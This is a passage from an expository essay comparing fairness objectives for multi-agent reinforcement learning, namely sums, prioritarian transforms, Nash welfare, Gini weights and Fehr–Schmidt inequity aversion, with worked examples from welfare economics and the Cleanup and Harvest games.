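Harsanyi assumes that each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which seems easier to meet for learning agents than for people. An agent that maximizes its expected return satisfies the axioms by construction, because it ranks lotteries by their expected return, with return as its utility. A trained agent may not maximize its return, but the designer can still use the return to define what is better for it.

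Comparing returns across agents is harder. Multiplying all of agent 2's rewards by 3 doesn't change its best response to any given behaviour of the others, but it can change which joint policy has the highest sum. For example, (10, 0) has a higher sum than (4, 4), but after the multiplication the options are (10, 0) and (4, 12), and the second has the higher sum. The plain sum requires what Blackorby and colleagues call "cardinal unit comparability". The designer may add a different constant to each agent's return, since constants cancel when one compares two options, but one unit must mean the same for every agent. The designer can't tell from the agents' behaviour whether it does. If the rewards all count parcels or all count euros, the unit is common and the sum has a clear meaning. If one agent earns points for speed and another for avoiding collisions, someone has to decide how many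 points of one are worth a point of the other, and adding the raw numbers sets that rate at one to one without saying so.

Adding up rewards can also count the same benefit twice. Ng separates a person's preferences from that person's welfare, because people care about each other. Adding up preferences that already give some weight to other people's welfare counts that welfare more than once, so he wants to add up welfare instead. The same can happen with agents. Suppose agent 1's reward is its own income plus half of agent 2's, while agent 2's reward is its own income alone. The sum is then agent 1's income plus 1.5 times agent 2's, so the designer has unintentionally given agent 2's income extra weight.

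Finally, the Pareto principle has a moral force for people that it lacks for programs. If everyone affected prefers an option, respect for them means that an observer needs a very good reason to overrule them. A warehouse robot's owner needs no such reason to override the robot's reward, because the owner wrote it and may change it tomorrow. The principle does have moral force when returns stand for what happens to people, such as a delivery company's customers. But then the designer also has to answer Sen's objection, because a reward of 10 for a delivery does not show how much the delivery benefited the customer.

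## The case for an objective that responds to how reward is spread

The arguments for the plain sum leave two options for someone who thinks the spread of returns matters in itself. One is to keep separability and transform each return before adding. The other is to give up separability and count the gaps between agents directly. Supporters of both accept a principle about transfers that goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton.

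### The Pigou–Dalton principle

The Pigou–Dalton principle counts moving some return from a richer agent to a poorer one as an improvement if three conditions hold. The poorer agent must gain exactly what the richer one loses, the poorer agent must not end up with more than the richer one, and no other agent's return may change (Adler, 2013, *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*).

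Moving 3 units from the first agent to the second turns (10, 0) into (7, 3). The sum of square roots rises from 3.16 to 4.38, the product from 0 to 21, and the Gini objective with weights 2 and 1 from 10 to 13. The plain sum stays at 10, so it satisfies only a weak form of the principle, under which such a transfer never lowers the objective. Maximin also satisfies only the weak form when there are three or more agents. For example, moving 3 units from the third agent to the second in (0, 4, 10) gives (0, 7, 7), and the minimum is still 0.

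A sum of rewards doesn't depend on how reward is spread, so maximizing it can leave a decision open. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) describes a road network with 40 long-distance commuters and 40 short-distance ones. The long-distance commuters have already been delayed once when they reach the last stretch, which has a faster link and a slower one. Minimizing total delay determines how many cars should use each link but not which cars, so the long-distance commuters may get the slower link as well.

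Accepting the Pigou–Dalton principle means accepting that spread matters, but the principle does not determine how much. It does not rank (10, 0) against (4, 4), because moving from the first to the second loses 2 units of return. The Gini objective with weights 1.2 and 1, which favoured (10, 0) earlier, also satisfies the principle. Among the generalized means, the principle restricts the exponent p to at most 1, as *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) explains, and its strict form also excludes p = 1, the plain sum. An exponent of 0.99 satisfies even the strict form, although it ranks most pairs of options as the sum does.

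### Priority and equality

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates two reasons for caring about how benefits are spread. He starts with Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The parent can move to a city, where the child with the handicap would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit assigns the healthy child 20 units of benefit and the other child 10 in the city, compared with 25 and 9 in the suburb. Each unit is an equal benefit, whoever receives it. The suburb has the higher sum, 34 to 30, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child with the handicap.

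An egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, can defend the city because the gap between the children is 10 there and 16 in the suburb. A prioritarian thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, and has no objection to the gap. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

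Neither view specifies how much extra weight the worse-off child should get, and a little is not enough to favour the city. The sum of square roots is higher for the suburb (8 against 7.63), and so is the product, or Nash welfare (225 against 200). Within the α-fair family, the city scores higher only when α exceeds about 1.88. Under a Gini objective, it does so only when the weight on the lower return is more than five times the weight on the higher one. Anyone who shares Nagel's judgement therefore needs an objective that gives the worse-off child considerably more priority than Nash welfare does.

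The standard formal version of prioritarianism applies a strictly concave function to each individual's well-being and sums the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), every ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, symmetry, continuity, separability and Pigou–Dalton has this form. Of these conditions, prioritarians and defenders of the plain sum therefore disagree only about Pigou–Dalton.

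| Objective | Pigou–Dalton | Separable | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Weak form only | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of strictly concave transforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini, strictly falling positive weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Weak form only | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |

Matthew Adler argues for giving priority to the worse off by treating each person as having a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, the better-off person has a claim to the outcome before the transfer and the worse-off person has a claim to the outcome after it, and each would gain the same amount. If a person's starting level affects the strength of their claim at all, the worse-off person's claim is stronger. Adler uses the same framework to defend separability. Other people's fortunes may affect how someone's life goes, but that person's own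 well-being already reflects this effect, so it is hard to see why the fortunes of unaffected people should also change the strength of the claim.

The egalitarian can answer with cases of comparative fairness. Suppose a scheduling system makes a user wait an hour. The wait is equally unpleasant whether everybody else waits an hour or five minutes, but the user can complain of unfair treatment only in the second case. A separable objective can't reflect this complaint, because the user's term depends only on the user's return. Parfit grants that some justice is comparative in this way, but he doubts that this makes inequality bad in itself. He compares a world where half the people are at 100 and half at 200, with neither half knowing the other exists, to a world where everyone is at 140. Someone who prefers the second world can explain this by concern for the people at 100. To object to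 the inequality itself, one has to think it matters even between people with no connection. Like the argument about the ancient Egyptians, this comparison counts for less among agents that share a road or a server.

### Levelling down

Parfit's main objection to egalitarianism, which he calls the Levelling Down Objection, is that egalitarians must regard a loss that removes inequality as an improvement in one respect, even if it benefits nobody. If returns fall from (10, 4) to (4, 4), the inequality disappears, but one agent loses 6 units and the other gains nothing. Parfit's own example is blinding the sighted without giving their eyes to the blind.

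Moderate egalitarians reply that levelling down is always worse on balance, because the loss of well-being outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) thinks this misses the point, since a theory can also be wrong about what makes an outcome better in some respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin challenges the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. He points out that other ideals conflict with this assumption too. For example, many people think it bad for the wicked to fare better than saints, even if changing this would benefit no one.

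*Prioritarianism* (2014) reports Ingmar Persson's argument that the levelling-down objection also applies to prioritarians, because levelling down removes the benefits with the least moral value and so raises the average value of those that remain. If moral value is the square root of each agent's return, the average value per unit of return does rise, from 0.37 at (10, 4) to 0.5 at (4, 4). But a prioritarian adds up moral value and has no reason to care about its average, and the total falls from 5.16 to 4.

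The moderate reply is good enough for someone who only needs a ranking of policies, since any Gini objective with positive weights ranks (10, 4) above (4, 4). The danger is that engineers can easily write a formula that does rank levelling down higher on balance. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares costs of (1, 2) with costs of (3, 3). The second option is worse for both agents, but the Gini index of inequality is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so a controller that minimizes the index picks the second. Total return minus λ times the gap between two agents has the same defect when λ exceeds 1. With λ = 1.5, (10, 4) scores 14 − 9 = 5 and (4, 4) scores 8.

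Prioritarians and egalitarians can also agree on a formula but disagree about the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that any ranking with the Pareto, symmetry, continuity and Pigou–Dalton properties can be written as the total minus a measure of inequality. For example, the sum of square roots ranks returns of (10, 0) equal to 2.5 for each agent, since √10 = 2√2.5. Those equal returns total 5, so (10, 0) can be scored as a total of 10 minus an inequality of 5. Returns of (4, 4) score 8 minus 0, so they rank higher, as they do under the sum of square roots. The designer has to decide whether to keep separability, but not whether inequality is bad in itself.

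### A theorem that singles out Nash welfare

Pigou–Dalton and separability still allow any concave transform. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, start from other axioms and arrive at a single objective. They consider one policy that serves n agents, each with its own reward function. An agent's value under a policy is its expected return over an episode of H steps. The designer wants a rule that scores policies, and Mandal and Gan require four things of it:

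1. Pareto optimality. A policy scores higher than another if it gives every agent at least as high a value and some agent a higher one.
2. Anonymity. Swapping the reward functions among the agents changes no scores.
3. Continuity. If policy B scores between A and C, some blend of A and C scores the same as B. The blend averages how often A and C visit each state and take each action there, which makes every agent's value a matching average.
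4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. Take policies A and B in one problem and C and D in another. If, for every agent, the ratio of its value under A to its value under B equals the ratio under C and D, the rule must rank A against B as it ranks C against D.

They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, only the product of the agents' values, or an increasing transformation of it such as its logarithm, satisfies all four axioms.

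The fourth axiom rules out the alternatives. Mandal and Gan's counterexample has one state and two actions. Action a gives agent 1 a reward of 1 and agent 2 a reward of ¼, and action b gives them 0 and ¾. Over eight steps, a policy that takes each action half the time has expected returns of (4, 4), and a policy that takes action a three-quarters of the time has expected returns of (6, 3). Multiplying agent 2's reward by 4 changes these to (4, 16) and (6, 12). The ratio between each agent's returns under the two policies stays the same, so the ranking of the policies should too.

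| Group objective | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (4, 16) | (6, 12) | Ranking reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 8 | 9 | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 4.18 | 6 | 5.91 | Yes |
| Maximin | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Generalized Gini, weights 3 and 1 | 16 | 15 | 28 | 30 | Yes |
| Nash welfare | 16 | 18 | 64 | 72 | No |

Under the plain sum, the rescaling changes the best of all policies even more, from taking action a at every step, for returns of (8, 2), to taking action b at every step, for returns of (0, 24). Under Nash welfare, the best policy takes action a three-quarters of the time both before and after the rescaling.

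Maximin also fails Pareto optimality. If agent 1 gets 1 whatever happens and agent 2 can get 1 or 2, the minimum is 1 either way, so maximin doesn't favor giving agent 2 the higher reward. The generalized Gini objective satisfies Pareto optimality if all its weights are positive, and both objectives satisfy anonymity and continuity. With weights of 2 and 1, the Gini scores tie in the earlier example, but Mandal and Gan find other rewards for which those weights fail too.

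A two-agent example shows why the axioms lead to the product. Suppose a rule ranked (2, 8) above (4, 4). Doubling agent 1's returns and halving agent 2's turns these into (4, 4) and (8, 2), so by the fourth axiom (4, 4) must rank above (8, 2). By anonymity, (8, 2) is as good as (2, 8), so (4, 4) must also rank above (2, 8), which contradicts the assumption. Ranking (4, 4) above (2, 8) leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the two options, which both have a product of 16, must be equally good. The same reasoning works for any two pairs with equal products, and Pareto optimality then ranks higher products above lower ones.

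The general proof adapts one that Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura published in 1979. Any list of positive returns lies between a low list that gives every agent the same small return and a high list that gives every agent the same large one. By continuity, some blend of the two is as good as the original list. The blend also gives every agent the same return, which becomes the original list's score. By the fourth axiom, multiplying each agent's returns by its own positive factor never changes how two lists compare. A lemma by Dale Osborne then implies that the score is an increasing function of a product of powers of the returns, and anonymity makes the powers equal. The proof uses the four actions to produce the high list, the low list and the two lists being compared.

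The proof covers only positive returns, but rewards in Mandal and Gan's model can be zero. If one agent's return is zero under every policy, the product is always zero, and maximizing Nash welfare no longer guarantees even Pareto optimality.

### The guarantee for each agent

Mandal and Gan also prove that the Nash-optimal policy gives every agent at least 1/n of its value under the maximin policy, provided the maximin policy gives everyone something. At the Nash optimum, no small shift towards another policy raises the sum of the logarithms. Write Vᵢ* for agent i's value at that optimum and Vᵢ for its value under any other policy. The condition becomes

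(V₁ − V₁*)/V₁* + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ*)/Vₙ* ≤ 0,

so the percentage gains and losses from switching add up to zero or less. Rearranged, V₁/V₁* + … + Vₙ/Vₙ* ≤ n. No term is negative, so none can exceed n.

The same argument works for any other policy, not only the maximin one, so it proves more than the theorem states. Under the Nash policy, every agent gets at least 1/n of the highest return it could get under any policy. In the two-action example with the original rewards, the Nash policy gives (6, 3). Agent 2 could get at most 6, so it receives exactly half. Maximizing the plain sum does not guarantee this. After the rescaling, it gives agent 1 a return of 0 out of a possible 8.

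Nash welfare's guarantee to each agent is weak when there are many agents, though many people would accept the trade it makes. Mandal and Gan construct a case in which one action gives everyone a tiny reward δ, while the other gives agent 1 almost nothing and everyone else 1. The maximin policy always takes the first action. With ten agents and δ = 0.01, the Nash policy takes it only about a tenth of the time. Compared with maximin, this raises the reward of nine agents from 0.01 to about 0.9 and cuts agent 1's from 0.01 to about 0.001. Nash welfare is also hard to learn, since the regret bounds in the same paper grow exponentially with the number of agents.

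### Does the independence axiom assume the answer?

The name of the fourth axiom is misleading. In its usual form, which Hall and colleagues state, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the ranking of two options depends only on the agents' utilities in those options. The plain sum satisfies that condition, but the added requirement that only ratios count excludes it.

Under this requirement, a designer's knowledge of the relative size of the agents' stakes cannot affect the ranking. In the example, moving from equal use of the actions to the Nash policy reduces agent 2's return from 4 to 3, or from 16 to 12 after the rescaling. If the designer has only changed the points awarded per parcel, the ranking should not change. If agent 2 now handles four times as many parcels, it loses 4 parcels instead of 1 while agent 1 still gains 2, so a designer who cares about parcels has a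 good reason to reverse the ranking. The axiom requires the same ranking in both cases. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) accordingly describes Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem as a characterization "without interpersonal utility comparisons". Someone who thinks that returns are comparable, as the plain sum requires, has no reason to accept the axiom.

Nash welfare depends on where zero is set for the returns. Adding a constant to the returns can change its ranking, as the choice of ν did earlier, but never changes the sum's. Multiplying one agent's returns by a positive constant can change the sum's ranking, but doesn't affect the ranking by Nash welfare.

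Shilov et al. and Hall et al. turn this into a design procedure. The engineer first asks what can be compared across agents, then uses theorems from social choice theory to narrow the choice of objective.

| What the designer can compare across agents | Objective |
|---|---|
| Only who is worse off | Maximin, if transfers to the worse-off are never bad |
| Nothing, but there is a benchmark outcome | Product of each agent's gain over the benchmark |
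| Sizes of gains and losses | Weighted sum |
| Gains, losses and levels | Mean return, adjusted by a measure of inequality |

Without the benchmark, the second row would contain only dictatorships, in which only one agent's return counts. The last row matters most here, because it shows that a designer with full information can still use the plain sum, by setting the adjustment to zero, but can also use a generalized Gini objective. Being able to add returns therefore doesn't prove that a designer should add them. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng objected to arguments for the sum that work by withholding information, and his objection applies equally to the theorem for Nash welfare.

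A water authority cannot verify how much a farmer gains from each unit of water, because crops, soil and seasons differ. Maximizing the sum of the gains would give all the water to the farmer with the highest gain per unit. Shilov and colleagues' model instead maximizes the product of the farmers' total gains, each raised to the power of that farmer's water rights. This divides the water in proportion to those rights, whatever the gains per unit are. With 30 units of water, two farmers with rights of 2 and 1 get 20 and 10. Many places already allocate irrigation water in proportion to rights.

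Because Nash welfare is unaffected by the scale of each person's reward, it can also fail to reflect real differences in need. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) defends Nash welfare, but concedes that in many one-off allocations it disregards differences between recipients and amounts to random assignment. If two patients want the only available dose and one needs it ten times as much, the product of their expected benefits ranks lotteries over who gets it exactly as it would if their needs were equal.

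Dividing each agent's return by its range over the available options removes the effect of units from the sum, but it lets an irrelevant option change how the others rank. Hall and colleagues give an example in which two agents' costs are (2, 4) for one option, (4, 2) for a second and (3, 3) for a third. Each agent's range is 2, so the first two options tie with a total of 3 after division. If the third option's costs change to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and the first option now has a lower total cost than the second, 1.33 against 1.67, although the original costs of those two options have not changed.

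The choice of objective also affects evaluation. The price of anarchy compares the welfare that self-interested agents reach with the best welfare available. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) describes a game in which rescaling one player's payoffs changes this measure if welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, but not if it is their product.

### Objectives that depend on rank

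The generalized Gini objective satisfies neither separability nor the ratio axiom, but it has a weaker kind of independence. If a choice does not affect an agent's return, and the agent ranks the same under both options, its exact return does not affect the comparison. Take the earlier choice between (8, 8) and (4, 15), with weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a third agent whom the choice does not affect. If the third agent has 4 or less, it ranks last under both options, and (8, 8) leads by 1 point. If it has 15 or more, it ranks first under both, and (4, 15) leads by 2. Its exact return matters only between 4 and 15, where its rank can differ between the options.

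This suggests a weaker axiom: an unaffected agent's return must not influence the ranking as long as the agent holds the same place under both options. With at least three agents, and together with continuity, symmetry and the Pareto principle, the axiom leads to objectives of the form

φ₁(R₍₁₎) + φ₂(R₍₂₎) + … + φₙ(R₍ₙ₎),

where R₍₁₎ is the lowest return and each φ is increasing. Full separability would make all the φs the same, which gives a sum of identical transforms. If one instead requires that adding a constant to everyone's return, or multiplying everyone's return by the same positive factor, never changes a ranking, the φs become straight lines and the result is a weighted sum of ranked returns. Pigou–Dalton then makes the weights fall from the lowest return to the highest.

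Lara Buchak offers a reason to want such weights. Like Harsanyi, she asks how an evaluator with an equal chance of being anyone would rank distributions, but she allows the evaluator to be cautious about risk in a way that expected utility theory forbids. For two agents, this evaluator's score is the lower return plus a fraction r(½) of the gap between the returns, where the function r describes the evaluator's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p², the fraction is ¼, so the score is ¾ of the lower return plus ¼ of the higher one. This is a Gini objective with weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and it gives (10, 0) a score of 2.5 and (4, 4) a score of 4. The argument depends on whether caution can justify violating the independence axiom, which Harsanyi relied on.

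Rank weights also offer a way out of a dilemma about large numbers. Under the sum of square roots, the total falls by 1 if the worst-off agent drops from 4 to 1, but a gain of 0.01 for each of 2,001 agents at 100 more than makes up for it. Many people would refuse to let such tiny gains justify the larger loss. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) prove that anyone who always refuses must accept maximin if they also accept replication invariance, the condition that copying every agent the same number of times never changes a ranking. Maximin favours a tiny gain to the worst-off agent even if it imposes substantial losses on any number of others.

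Weights that halve at each rank (1, ½, ¼ and so on) avoid both extremes. The weights on all the other agents add up to less than 1, so gains of 0.01 for each of them can never outweigh a loss of 3 for the worst-off agent. But the worst-off agent doesn't have absolute priority, because a loss of 3 for everyone else outweighs a gain of 0.01 for it. These weights lack replication invariance, which means that duplicating every agent can change which outcome ranks higher. With two agents, (0, 7) scores 3.5 and (1, 4) scores 3. With two copies of each agent, (0, 0, 7, 7) scores only 2.63, while (1, 1, 4, 4) still scores 3. An engineer who tunes such an objective in a small simulation and then deploys twice as many agents may find that it favours a different policy.

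### Which tasks call for it

How reward is spread plausibly matters when each return measures what happens to a different person. Mandal and Gan mention vaccine distribution and maternal health care, where the total can be high even though some patients get nothing. The relevant return may cover more than one episode. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off at the moment or over their whole lives, and a ride-hailing company faces a similar question on a smaller scale. A passenger who waits a long time on Monday and a short time on Tuesday has little cause for complaint over the week, unlike a passenger in a remote suburb who waits a long time every day. An objective that looks at one day at a time treats the two alike on Monday.

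This complaint does not apply to interchangeable robots with a single owner. The owner may still dislike an uneven workload because it wears out some machines early, but can include that wear in the reward and add up the rewards as before. In Parfit's terms, equality here is valuable only as a means.

The number of agents and the rules of the game do not show which case applies. In the game Clean Up, agents gather apples that grow only if some agents clean a river. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares a team that harvests 1,405 apples and has a Nash welfare of 65 with a team that harvests 1,353 and has a Nash welfare of 270. If one company owns all the agents, the first team is better by 52 apples. If each agent gathers food for a different household, the second team's more even division is worth losing 52 apples.

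## The case for changing each agent's own reward through inequity aversion

As the earlier prisoner's dilemma showed, a good group objective does not stop agents from defecting if each learns only from its own reward. One response is to change that reward. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) does this with a model that economists use to explain why people cooperate. Each agent still learns independently, but it loses some reward whenever it earns more or less than the others.

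### Sequential social dilemmas

Hughes and colleagues extend the prisoner's dilemma to N agents that act over many steps, so that cooperating and defecting are whole policies instead of single moves. When ℓ agents cooperate, the cooperators' average return is R_c(ℓ) and the defectors' is R_d(ℓ). A Schelling diagram plots two curves against ℓ, which here is the number of other agents that cooperate. One curve shows what an agent gets by joining them, R_c(ℓ+1), and the other shows what it gets by defecting, R_d(ℓ).

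For two agents, the diagram has only two points on each curve. These are the values for the earlier prisoner's dilemma:

| Other agents cooperating | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |

A game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. Agents do better when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. A cooperator does better when all cooperate than when defectors exploit it.
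3. Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many others cooperate (greed), or in both cases.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent may defect out of fear that the others will defect, or out of greed for the larger reward it gets by defecting while they cooperate. Greed is the only motive to defect in Chicken, while fear is the only one in Stag Hunt, where an agent that trusts the others to cooperate has no reason to defect.

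Hughes and colleagues study dilemmas that are also intertemporal, which means that a defecting policy earns the most over any short enough period. The damage to the group comes later, so a learning agent has to connect that damage with something it did many steps earlier.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, agents eat apples from a field, and each apple gives a reward of 1. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Every episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow. An agent can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but it has to leave the field to do so and gets no reward for cleaning. Clean water is a public good, since all agents benefit from it whether or not they helped clean.

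In Harvest, apple regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby, not on cleaning water. An apple grows back on an empty spot with a probability per step of 0.05 if three or more apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains and 0 if none do. Eating the last apples in a patch therefore destroys it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. This is a commons dilemma, in which agents must hold back from using up a shared resource.

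In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam that costs the sender 1 and the target 50.

Nobody can work out the Schelling diagrams of such games by hand, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents in altered versions. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. The agents' returns met the conditions for a social dilemma in both games.

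### Fehr and Schmidt's utility function

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed their model of inequity aversion in 1999. If the agents' rewards are r₁, …, r_N, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents. The weight α, which has nothing to do with α-fairness, penalizes agent i for being behind others. The weight β penalizes it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. Suppose three agents get 10, 4 and 1, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The middle agent is 6 behind one agent and 3 ahead of the other, so its utility is 4 − 6/2 − 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.25.

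Guilt and envy have opposite effects on the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0, so its utility is 5 − 5β. Cooperating would give it 3, which is better if β exceeds 0.4. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma as (T − R)/(T − S), where T is the reward for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation and S the reward for cooperating against a defector. Guilt above this threshold removes greed and turns the game into a Stag Hunt.

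The fear of cooperating alone remains, and envy makes it worse, because a lone cooperator's utility is −5α, while defecting would give it 1. With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), an agent should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. With α = 1, the required probability rises to 86%. Envy therefore makes cooperation harder to start in a game without punishment.

### Smoothing rewards over time

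Agents in Cleanup and Harvest eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be misleading. Two agents that take turns eating would look unequal at every step. Hughes and colleagues instead compare smoothed reward traces. Agent j's trace at step t is

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a number the designer chooses to control how quickly old rewards fade. At every step, agent i receives its ordinary reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, with the traces in place of r₁, …, r_N in the gaps. Each agent can observe everyone's trace.

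For example, suppose γλ = 0.9. If two agents take turns eating one apple per step, their traces settle at about 5.3 for the agent that ate last and 4.7 for the other. If one agent eats at every step and the other never does, the traces approach 10 and 0.

Smoothing also makes the penalties larger than you would expect from α and β. An agent that stays ahead of everyone loses β for a new apple at once, 0.9β at the next step, 0.81β at the one after, and so on, for a total of about 10β. If β is above 0.1, this total penalty is larger than the reward of 1 for eating the apple. This may be one reason the strongest results in Hughes and colleagues' search came from a β of only 0.05, with an α of 5.

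### Results in 2018

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that learns both a policy and an estimate of future reward. Each agent saw a 15-by-15 window around itself. Ordinary A3C agents did not reach a good collective outcome in either game.

| Change to the agents' rewards | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for being ahead | Large gain in total reward if most of the group has the penalty | Small gain when all five agents have it |
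| Penalty for being behind | No gain | Large gain, even when one agent in five has it, but with heavy losses to fines |

In Cleanup, a group of five guilty agents typically ended up with two that cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this creates apples for the others to eat. In Harvest, the guilt signal is noisier because who is ahead depends on a quickly changing arrangement of apples.

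Envy works through the fining beam. An envious agent in Harvest gains by fining agents that eat too fast, and those agents learn to eat more slowly. This helps in Harvest because eating slowly both avoids fines and preserves the apples. In Cleanup, a fined agent still has to discover that it should clean. Fining is also wasteful, because each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples. The total reward in Harvest was far below the number of apples eaten.

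A calculation in the paper's supplement helps explain why one guilty agent is not enough. In the short term, each defector earns d and each cooperator earns a lower amount c. If a share s of a large group cooperates, a guilty defector's penalty is βs(d − c), so defecting yields less reward than cooperating only if βs is greater than 1. With β = 2, for example, more than half the group must be cooperating. The threshold is higher than in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperation has not yet produced a benefit. Because smoothing penalizes an agent repeatedly for the same lead, even a small β can produce a large enough total penalty.

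Hughes and colleagues call agents with a guilt penalty but no envy penalty "quite exploitable". A selfish agent that joins them can stay in the apple field while they clean. The cleaners earn less than the newcomer, so the guilt penalty doesn't apply to them, and without an envy penalty they have no incentive to punish it.

The researchers also delayed the penalties without changing how they calculated them. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. Inequity aversion thus helped with credit assignment. Without it, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward immediately, while the loss is spread over hundreds of later steps and mixed with the effects of other agents' actions. A penalty that arrives when the agent pulls ahead is much easier to learn from. But this weakens the experiment as an argument for equality. If much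 of the benefit comes from the penalty's timing, another signal that arrives at the right moment might work as well without comparing anyone's rewards.

Three small games show how the penalties affect agents' behavior when there is no collective problem to solve. Two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples, even though they could only lose reward by doing so. Envious agents pressed a button that removed the other agent's apples, even though they gained none themselves.

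### What the agents' utilities add up to

The envious agents in the last game are levelling down, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows when a whole group's utilities would favour this. The derivation below, which is not an experimental result, assumes that all agents have the same α and β and leaves out smoothing.

Take any two agents. The one with less reward loses α/(N−1) times the gap between them, and the one with more loses β/(N−1) times the gap. Adding up all the utilities therefore gives

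total reward − (α + β)/(N−1) × (sum of the gaps between all pairs).

To see how much each agent's reward counts, sort the rewards from lowest to highest. The reward in position k is the higher one in k − 1 pairs and the lower one in N − k pairs. Its weight in the sum is therefore

1 + (α + β) × (N + 1 − 2k)/(N − 1).

The weights fall in equal steps from 1 + (α + β) for the lowest earner to 1 − (α + β) for the highest. As long as α + β is at most 1, the weighted sum is a generalized Gini objective. With three agents and α + β = 0.5, the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These are half the earlier weights of 3, 2 and 1, so they rank options the same way. For five agents, the weights are as follows.

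| α + β | Lowest earner | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

A designer who gives agents this utility and then sums their utilities is therefore using a non-separable objective. If α + β is above 1, the sum rises when the highest earner loses reward, even if no other agent gains any.

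However, no agent maximizes this sum. Suppose α = 1.2 and β = 0.3 in a group of five. If the highest earner loses 1 unit of reward, its utility falls by 0.7, while the other four agents' utilities rise by 0.3 each. The sum rises by 0.5, but the highest earner still has a reason to avoid the loss.

Fines can create the opposite conflict, in which an agent gains by hurting the group. Suppose agent 1 has a reward of 0 and the other four have 4 each, with α = 5 and no guilt. If agent 1 fines agent 5, the rewards become −1, 4, 4, 4 and −46. Agent 1's utility rises slightly, from −20 to −19.75, because it is no longer behind agent 5. But the total reward falls from 16 to −35, and the sum of the agents' inequity-averse utilities falls from −4 to −297.5.

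### Later tests in the same games

Later experiments have reproduced some of the benefits, but these are sensitive to the setup. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained two agents in a harder Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity-averse agents averaged a combined reward of 0.14 per step, barely more than the 0.12 for selfish agents, and both agents cleaned in only two of the ten runs. Rewards were more equal than among selfish agents, mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents earned less than selfish ones, 0.43 against 0.49.

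Wei and colleagues' own method did better, with 0.31 in Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest. It gives each agent a weighted generalized mean of its own and the other agent's returns, so an agent benefits when the other does well, and benefits more when their returns are close. It also uses future returns. Hughes and colleagues' agents compare only past rewards, so a guilty agent may see a cleaner as far behind even when the cleaner is about to eat.

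*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports experiments that point to the same weakness. It tests Hughes and colleagues' method with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm, and averages the results over eight training runs. The table gives the results for five agents in Cleanup.

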